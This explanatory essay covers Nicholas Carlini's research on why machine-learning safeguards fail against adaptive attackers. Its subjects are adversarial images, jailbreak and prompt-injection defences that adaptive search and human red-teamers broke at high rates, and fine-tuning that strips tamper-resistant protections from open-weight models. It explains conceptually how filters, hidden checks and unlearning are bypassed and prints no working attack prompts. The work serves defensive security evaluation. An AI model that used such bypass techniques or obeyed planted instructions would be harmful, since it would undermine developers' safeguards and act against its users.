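# Nicholas Carlini on whether AI safeguards hold against determined attackers

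## Carlini's argument and its origin in image classifiers

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher who studies how machine learning systems fail under deliberate attack. After finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, he joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind. His home page lists six best-paper awards for this work from security and machine learning conferences. In March 2025 he left for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he left because DeepMind's leadership had made security research too hard to publish, and he committed to Anthropic for only a year. He seems to have stayed longer, since in 2026 the blogger Simon Willison passed on a report that Carlini was meeting the US Commerce Department in a dispute over Anthropic's models.

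Carlini's argument is about safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Some are built into the model, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests, and others are added around it, such as filters. Carlini thinks safeguards often work on average but tend to fail in the worst case, when a capable person studies them for weaknesses. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he agreed that the biggest reason is that an attacker needs only some attempts to succeed, while a defender has to win nearly every time. The next biggest reason, he said, is that "the attacker goes second". The defender has to commit to one scheme, and the attacker can then spend six months on that scheme alone, using everything the field has learned in the meantime.

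Carlini said in the interview that a correct defence almost certainly exists, and that he would find it hard to write down a single attack that beats all possible defences. He only has to beat the particular defence he is attacking. In some cases, though, the attacker has to move first. In data poisoning, someone plants malicious text on the web, hoping that a company will train a model on it, and the company can choose its filters afterwards. Carlini thinks defence may be the easier side there.

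What follows uses a few terms from computer security. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and a claim of security means little without one. A static evaluation tests a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Red-teaming means having people or programs try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack gets the forbidden result. The same safeguard can have a very low rate in a static evaluation and a very high one against an adaptive attack.

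### Cats and guacamole

Carlini came to these views through image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) used a photograph of a tabby cat, which a leading network of its day labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly see, the same network labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. The example matters because any five-year-old gets it right, though Carlini acknowledged that this particular mistake is harmless.

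Such errors are easy to produce because an attacker can use the same calculation that trains the network. Developers train a network by gradient descent, repeatedly calculating which small change to each internal parameter would make the network's answers less wrong, then making those changes. An attacker can leave the parameters alone and run the calculation on the picture to find which small changes to the pixels would make the answer more wrong. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told the audience. This surprised him as a security researcher, because ordinary compiled software has no comparable method, and people have to hunt for its bugs one at a time.

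Carlini offers a geometric intuition for why a tiny change is enough. Even a thumbnail image consists of thousands of numbers, so it can be altered in thousands of independent directions. A change in a random direction rarely alters the classification, but there is nearly always some direction in which another category is very close. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explores a related idea by generating images that an ordinary network assigns to one category with over 90% confidence, then estimating how many dimensions the set of such images fills. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of one category vary along perhaps 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image in it. Across 18 networks, those that withstood attack better had smaller sets,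 though even the best remained far above the figure for real photographs. The evidence is a correlation plus a simplified mathematical model, so the explanation is still a hypothesis, but a decent one.

### Defences that failed under study

The record suggests that testing a defence is hard, even though attacks are this mechanical. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defences disrupted the calculation that an attacker follows, for instance by adding randomness or a step with no usable slope, but did little to correct the network's errors. The standard attack failed as a result, which made the defences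 look robust. Athalye and colleagues found ways to approximate the gradients that the attack needed. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each defence's paper.

Some defences lost most of their claimed accuracy. One team resized and padded each image at random, measured 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, and dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero. PixelDefend, which used a second network to clean up each image first, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Another defence, which combined a new way of encoding pixels with training on adversarial examples, fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is worse than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. The study left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs, so its count doesn't cover them.

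Athalye and colleagues also stated the asymmetry behind Carlini's later talks, that an attacker needs to show only one way through a defence, while a defender must show that there is none. They urged everyone who proposes a defence to try adaptive attacks on it first. Many did, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose authors had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. This is probably stronger evidence for Carlini's thesis than the 2018 study, since these defenders knew the advice and had tried to follow it.

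### The 2024 talk to alignment researchers

Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to people who work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. He introduced himself as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come". As he understood it, their problem was that chatbots seem aligned in ordinary use but not when someone tries to make them misbehave. His own field, adversarial machine learning, had spent ten years on a simpler version of this problem.

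Carlini began by demonstrating an attack on a defence from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top security conferences. The classifier had 92% accuracy on clean images. When he ran the paper's own attack, accuracy on a subset of the images rose to 100%, a sign that something was wrong with the attack, since an attack should lower accuracy. He changed one character, and accuracy under attack fell to about 5%.

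In his written account, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) identifies the defence as Sabre and describes breaking four releases of its code, each by altering a line or so. Under his attack, the final release was 4% accurate. He also lists warning signs that reviewers could have caught. For example, the Sabre paper reported roughly 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change pixels enough to turn any picture plain grey. Sabre's developers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They more or less conceded Carlini's point, because this means they had not tested Sabre against anyone who had studied it.

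This is only one defence, and Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that it was abnormally easy to break, taking an hour or two, though he then partly took back "abnormally". Its failure is better evidence about reviewing at a top conference than about whether robust classifiers are possible. Carlini expected that objection in the talk and turned to the field's best results. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cat, truck and airplane. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack had been rising steadily enough to project about 90% by 2024, but it then flattened. He said that after some 9,000 papers, the field had made very limited progress on this one small problem.

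Later results support his argument. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record from 71% to 74% by using more computing power and using it more efficiently. By July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed 98 defended models, the newest from 2024, with a best score of 75.28% and an average of 53.44%. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people also score only about 90% on the altered images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer look like what the label says. The right target is therefore human performance rather than 100%, which leaves a gap of about 15 points. The same team estimated that closing it by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

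Commercial chatbots that accept images also have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models with faintly altered pictures. In their larger tests, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

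Carlini granted that his field may have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who can see the whole model and change any pixel. His main advice was therefore to choose a research problem that isn't a more general version of adversarial examples, "because if it is, you're going to lose." He said there were many ways to do this but did not list them.

Some of Carlini's audience worried less about attackers than about a model that goes wrong unprompted, for example by happening to discover how to deceive its user. Carlini answered that an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone who is trying to cause a failure cannot cause it, it will not happen by chance either, because the adversary could have used anything that could happen by chance. This seems right if the adversary controls everything that chance could vary and really cannot succeed, but a test team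 that finds no attack has not shown that none exists. An adversary's success also does not show that the same failure will happen by chance, since one that takes a skilled attacker a week to produce may never happen by accident.

### Adversarial training, a partial exception

One family of defences has held up. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples and training the network to classify them correctly, again and again. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

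$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network and $L$ a measure of how wrong its answer is. The inner part picks the most damaging change $\delta$ that moves no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$ (on CIFAR-10 usually 8/255 of the full range). The outer part adjusts the network so that even this change does little damage. The training attack has to be strong, since a network trained only against weak attacks fails against better ones. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the leading version in 2018, which kept 47% accuracy under their attacks.

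Carlini puts the usual result at 50%, 60% or maybe 70% for the type of attack used in training. He believes the results reported for most published variants of the method, so he rarely attacks them. He says that picking defences that look odd to him inflates his success rate. His record is therefore not a representative sample of all defences.

Carlini called 70% a remarkable achievement by the standards of machine learning, but said that to an attacker it means trying four times, after which one attempt has probably worked. If a defence holds 70% of the time and the tries are independent, all four fail with probability $0.7^4$, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. Two tries give slightly better than even odds. At 99.999%, the sort of reliability he contrasted with this, four tries would succeed about once in 25,000.

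The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. The 70% is the share of test images on which the network withstands the attack. An attacker who can choose among four different pictures does have a roughly 76% chance that at least one will work, but an attacker who must disguise one particular picture may get the same result every time. The 70% is an upper limit, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a better attack may turn up. The defense also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

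### Whether language models are easier to defend

After the talk, Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might. An image classifier takes in about a million continuously adjustable numbers, while a prompt is perhaps a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand, so an attacker has far fewer inputs to search. But he worried about how to check whether a defence for a language model works. He said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked, and he did not think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

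*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, 2025) develops this argument at length. Its clearest example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Success against an image classifier is easy to define, because the attacker only has to make a small change that produces a wrong label. There is no formula for "harmful", so researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge the output. That judge makes mistakes, and attackers can mislead it. A developer who built the same judge into the defence would get a perfect score, because the defence would block every output the judge marks as harmful. There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker can put in the prompt, since harmful output is unwelcome whatever the prompt looks like.

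Searching for attacks also works less well on language models than on image classifiers. Text is made of discrete pieces, so an attacker can't change it slightly the way one can change a pixel, and the gradient is much less useful for guiding the search. As of early 2025, skilled people writing prompts by hand still beat the automated methods. Carlini told *Cognitive Revolution* that he found this bizarre, since a language model is a mathematical object like any other. A low attack success rate might therefore reflect only a weak search.

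One objection Rando and colleagues consider is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than fixing classifiers, because "guacamole" is sometimes the right answer but instructions for a bomb never are, so a developer could suppress them in every context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, so it is hard to define what a model should never output and harder to check that it doesn't. They make similar complaints about prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads, which make it act against its user's wishes) and about protections for open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can retrain. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept this for the average case, but write that in the worst case the field has "barely improved". Carlini and others later tested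 that judgement on twelve published language-model defences.

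## Twelve language-model defences tested by adaptive attackers

By 2025, researchers usually tested a new language-model defence either with a fixed set of jailbreaks or prompt injections that had worked on earlier models, or with a general-purpose attack program run on a small budget and not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined whether defences that pass such tests also withstand an attacker who studies them. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They attacked twelve recent defences, most with published attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They concluded that researchers were testing language-model defences less rigorously than their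 predecessors had tested image classifiers a decade earlier.

### How the tests worked

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker can see everything inside the model, including its parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker with scores can't see inside the model, but can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. A plain black-box attacker can also send inputs, but sees only the final text.

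At every level they assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break. They take this approach from cryptography, which since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 has usually assumed that the enemy knows how the system is built. A defence may still rely on limits to the attacker's computing power, as encryption does, but then breaking it must take more computation than any existing technology can provide. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

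The attacks belong to four families: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. For each defence, the team picked the methods it expected to work best and checked the successes by hand. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and files for a user while an attacker plants text to redirect it. The automated search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Its attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked, a much stricter test of a defence than the share of tries that work.

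### Results by type of defence

| Type | Defence | Static test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt-based | RPO | not given | 96–98% |
| Trained-in | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Trained-in | Circuit Breakers | not given | 100% |
| Trained-in | StruQ | not given | every case |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 15–28% | 90% or more |
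| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | not given | bypassed every time |
| Hidden check | MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The filter rows are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the MELON row is for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Prompt-based defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences. The 1% success rate for the static attack makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, since the figure seems to come from running it on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static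 attack worked in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and in 30% with no defence.

Trained-in defences train the model further on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections. Like image classifiers trained only against weak attacks, all three failed against stronger ones.

Filters are separate models that scan the main model's inputs or outputs. Many of the attacks that got past them did not look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of innocent text. Two of the filters already blocked too much. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, but it completed only 39% behind either Protect AI or PIGuard, even though PIGuard resisted attacks better. PromptGuard had almost no effect on ordinary tasks (72% completed), but the search got past it in 94% of scenarios.

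Hidden checks depend on information the attacker supposedly does not have. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past the check every time, and also made the main model do a different task from the one assigned, about as accurately as when there was no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, MELON infers that planted text caused them. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios when given no information about this check, and in 95% when given the published description and the code.

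Results also depended on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the static attack never worked, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% (Spotlighting) to 81% with one. The drop from 75% to 47% is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that prompt-based defences add no robustness, although the search's results vary a lot from run to run. The team believes a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

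### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in the human red-teaming, an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They typed the text to be planted into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was running. In every challenge, at least one participant succeeded.

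People and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all of them, and the search in 69%. The comparison was uneven, with up to several hundred people against a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, so the search was roughly as good as a strong individual. The scenarios for each defence were also similar, because they used the same pair of tasks (the user's and the attacker's) and differed mainly in the model.

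Most individual submissions failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so MELON made attacks harder, even though someone eventually got through. But with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the rise probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how hard they tried. Rates per submission are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works.

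Automated attackers have since caught up with people, at least on one set of contest scenarios. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated red-teamer, which they trained at OpenAI, that found more successful attacks on those scenarios than people had.

### What counts as evidence of security

A claim that a defence is robust covers every attack that its threat model allows, but a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Write $s(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$, $A$ for the set of all allowed attacks and $T$ for the ones in the test. Then

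$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

Researchers can measure the left side, but anyone relying on the defence needs to know the right side. One attack that works nearly every time therefore shows that the defence is broken, while a low measured success rate is only weak evidence that it holds. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it.

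A later experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much a model's measured resistance can depend on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios, with the protections outside the model switched off. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon withstood 150 tries in essentially every scenario, so a developer who had only those attackers might have reported a nearly perfect defence. When Argon itself ran the attack, it withstood 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of 320 in 66%.

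There has still been progress against known attacks. Kurakin and colleagues write that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks collected in a public human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But Nasr and colleagues argue that success against known attacks is misleading evidence of security. The public collections are small, and developers often use the same kinds of attack to build the defence. Fitting the known cases too closely still brings some benefit in most of machine learning, but in security the attacker can look for whatever the developer left out. Nasr and colleagues found that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

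Nasr and colleagues also warn that attackers can fool automated judges, and their own scoring had a similar problem when they tested StruQ. The attacking model earned high scores unrelated to the defence by exploiting a general habit of language models, so the team checked its results by hand. Even AgentDojo's scoring, which inspects what the agent did, was sometimes wrong in the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

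The paper advises researchers who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since they are well placed to know its weaknesses, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. It also advises AI companies to tell their human red-teamers which defences are running and how they work. Some researchers have begun to follow this standard. For example, *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a newer defence against prompt injection, includes a test in which the attacker has a description of the defence, sees which actions it blocked and gets 200 tries per case.

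#### The comparison with cryptography

Carlini made the same complaint more sharply in a guest lecture at Harvard on 18 September 2025, a few weeks before the study appeared. According to Ege Cakar, a student who wrote up the lecture, Carlini said that security evaluations in machine learning are all ill-defined at present. He said a cryptographer would "get desk rejected", or turned down by the editors without review, for reporting that several people on Twitter had spent a few hours on a new scheme without breaking it.

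He then compared the standards for "secure" and "broken" in three fields. He had made the comparison at least as early as 2019, in the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, where he credited it to David Evans and labelled the numbers as attack success rates. Cryptographers call a scheme secure if an attack succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, and broken if someone raises that to $2^{-127}$, even though the attack is still hopeless in practice. For ordinary computer systems, the figures are $2^{-32}$, about one in four billion, and $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. In machine learning, they are $2^{-1}$ and $2^{0}$, so a defence counts as secure if attacks work half the time and as broken only if they always work.

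The numbers are partly a joke, but cryptographers are strict because small weaknesses tend to become larger ones. In the same class, the course's teacher, Boaz Barak, described the history of MD5, a 1991 method for computing short fingerprints of files. Researchers found a flaw in one component in 1993, and by 2004 they could make two files with the same fingerprint. Many people dismissed the early results as academic, but in 2012 investigators discovered spyware that had used this weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate.

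Machine learning researchers can't simply adopt cryptographers' thresholds. Cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must achieve, define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, and double the work of a brute-force attack by adding one bit to the key. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, or a comparable way to make a language model twice as hard to attack. The useful part of the comparison is the requirement that a security claim specify which attackers it covers and hold up against a serious attempt by them.

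### How far the results reach

The attack success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the team mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and these benchmarks measure different things. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a set phrase, whereas an attack on MELON had to make an agent carry out an unauthorised action.

The team also tested most of the defences singly, while a company would normally combine several. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked against combinations, and some of their data supports this. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, so each filter can be compared on the plain and hardened models. With the hardened model, the attack success rate went from 61% to 64% for PIGuard, stayed at 94% for Protect AI and 82% for Model Armor, and fell from 99% to 95% for PromptGuard.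 MELON improved the most, from 95% to 84%. If the protections had failed independently, the second one should have helped at least a little every time. These results cover only pairs, though, so they are weak evidence about a stack that also includes monitoring, limits on accounts and human review.

All twelve defences broke, but the team did not test every kind. It left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios, and it noted that such designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that defences enforced outside the model have not yet faced an attacker who knows them and optimises against them. One simple version has done well in a separate test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses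 in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a check on the output in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret is presumably much easier than judging whether an email is authorised, so this success may not carry over to agents in general.

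Perhaps the most serious objection is that the attackers had too much help. The search attack received a filter's confidence score after each try, and a deployed service may hide that score. Nasr and colleagues reply that an evaluation should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of a particular attacker, so security should not depend on the attacker being weak or ignorant. The contest partly supports them, since participants got past every filter without knowing whether one was running, though they could see the agent's reasoning.

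This reply convincingly answers the claim that a defence is secure, but it is a weaker guide to how often attacks will succeed in practice, which depends heavily on feedback and repeated tries. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may get only one try and not see the result. That attacker could practise elsewhere first, but Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks developed on small open-weight models did not carry over to GPT-5. The attacker may therefore need to practise on the target model itself. For widely sold models, that often requires only an account, and a jailbreaker has such access by definition.

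Hiding details also has a drawback for defenders. Rando and colleagues, who retitled their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for a 2026 conference, accept that complex and partly secret systems have protected users from harmful content. But they object that secrecy keeps outside researchers from testing those systems properly, so weaknesses can go unnoticed until somebody exploits them.

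Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they recommend using filters as a limited part of a broader defence.

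## Protections that must survive release: open weights, unlearning and artists' images

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change a filter the day after someone gets past it, or close the attacker's account. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither, because anyone can download the model and alter it in private for as long as they like, without any filters the developer might have used. An artist who posts a picture online is in a similar position, since anyone who saves the file keeps that version for good.

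Carlini's point that the attacker goes second therefore applies most strongly here. A single success is also enough, because anyone who strips a model's safeguards can share the stripped copy with everyone else.

### Two defences against retraining

Most open-weight models refuse harmful requests only because they were trained to, and more training can undo this. A few steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) are often enough. In 2024, two research teams published methods for preventing this, RepNoise and TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Carlini is a co-author, though he told Cognitive Revolution that he only advised and that students did the technical work.

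RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. It aims to remove the harmful information altogether. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning would break the defense.

The main version of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scramble the model's representations of a dangerous subject, such as the biology relevant to weapons. They then simulate attackers who fine-tune the model to restore the knowledge, and adjust the parameters so that these attacks fail. In symbols,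 they look for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{1}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a$ is a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ the parameters after it. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked model is still guessing on the dangerous subject, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. This is adversarial training with an attacker who changes parameters instead of pixels. But the image version trains against the most damaging change it can find, while TAR trains against an average over the attacks its developers thought to include.

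Tamirisa and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. They tested 28 attacks and originally claimed that their method resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

#### The re-test

Qi and colleagues tested the models that the two teams had released, under each team's stated threat model. They began with the developers' own code and settings. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning examples, because the original test had used a fixed order and so gave the same result every time. They ran each attack five times with different shuffles, at three learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters). At two of the three rates, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 model the developers had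 started from.

TAR failed in much the same way. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks left the model scoring no better than chance on the biology questions, and that the third raised its score to about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, compared with about 70% for the model before TAR. The original numbers fell within the range of the new runs, so there is no sign that either team misreported its results. Each had in effect published the result of a single run, but results varied widely between runs, and an attacker can repeat an attack many times and keep the best result.

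Other small changes mattered too. Attacks on both defences worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard library. With a slightly different training schedule, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed consistently restored most of the score. The testers also raised the accuracy of the first released version of TAR from about 25% to more than 45% without fine-tuning, by putting the questions in the model's ordinary chat format and taking the answer from its full reply.

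Averaging results across 28 attacks also made TAR look more robust than it was, since an attacker would choose the kind that works. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that one common, lightweight kind of fine-tuning largely broke TAR, but it accounted for only 2 of the attacks and hardly affected the average in their main table. Twenty of the 28 were variations on one approach with one dataset.

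Perhaps the most damaging result is that training on harmless data undid much of the protection in both models. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its developers had classed as safe to keep restored most of its score on weapons-related biology. Training on other material should not bring back knowledge that a model has really lost, so the knowledge had apparently stayed in both models and the defences had only made it harder to reach.

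#### Carlini's diagnosis and the reply

Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that he assumed TAR was broken as soon as he read the paper, because each argument for it resembled one made for an image defence that had failed. He said this kind of defence makes the attacker's gradients hard to follow, as the obfuscated-gradient defences of 2018 did. The re-test by Qi and colleagues supports this for TAR. They found that the attacks TAR stopped had gone wrong in their first few steps, where the gradients were so large that the updates probably wrecked the model, and that a more stable attack succeeded.

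He also criticized TAR for training against attackers that were too weak, an old mistake in adversarial training. He said the simulated attacks took only one step, but Tamirisa and colleagues write that they used 64, so Carlini seems to have been wrong about the number. His broader criticism still fits their results. When they varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, each increase made the resistance last longer, and the attacks in the re-test ran for 1,000 steps.

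Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They traced the chat-format weakness to dangerous material mistakenly included in the data used to preserve ordinary abilities, and they retrained the model without it. They also found that a software bug had made their test attacks reuse shuffles from training. After they fixed it, results at 1,000 steps varied, as they had in the re-test, and in their revised paper they claim consistent resistance only up to about 500 steps. Across 26 attacks, the new model averages 35% on the biology questions, against 61% to 66% for rival methods. The protection lowers its general-knowledge score from 67% to 55%, and Qi and colleagues found that the new version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

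This is still a clear improvement on the rivals, but a developer can't enforce a limit of 500 steps. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes, some of which certify that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful because a guard may arrive before the safe is opened, but nobody will interrupt a person who is retraining a downloaded model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model, since they could then train their own, but attackers could stay within that budget and still run far more than 500 steps. They concede that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, and that it should only supplement other measures. It may still raise an attacker's costs, and Qi and colleagues think that weaker defences could help keep ordinary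 users from removing safeguards by accident.

Newer work is also largely critical of this approach. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can defeat these defenses. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal. People who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

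### Removing knowledge or leaving it out

Carlini also has broader doubts about unlearning. In the February 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he said that removing a body of knowledge may be much harder than changing a fact. Researchers can edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edit may hold for ordinary questions. But Carlini said that a little fine-tuning may bring the old fact back.

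Leaving a subject out of the training data looks safer, and Carlini called it "in some sense" provably correct, since a model that was never trained on his Social Security number cannot repeat it. But older numbers followed a pattern based on where a person was born, so a capable model that had learned the pattern might work out the first five digits.

His main objection is that capable models can learn from text in the prompt. A user could give a model that knows no biology the textbooks for an undergraduate biology course and then ask the question. Carlini said this had sounded absurd to him until Google's Gemini, given a book about a language with almost no speakers, managed the homework exercises. A developer who filters the data wants a model that learns quickly from a few examples in every subject except one, and Carlini thinks this is "asking for trouble". He also pointed out that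 a model with no concept of weapons or death would have no reason to refuse when someone supplied the instructions and asked for help. He thought developers were more likely to succeed by teaching a model about harm and training it to refuse, though he was sceptical of every option and wanted people to try them all.

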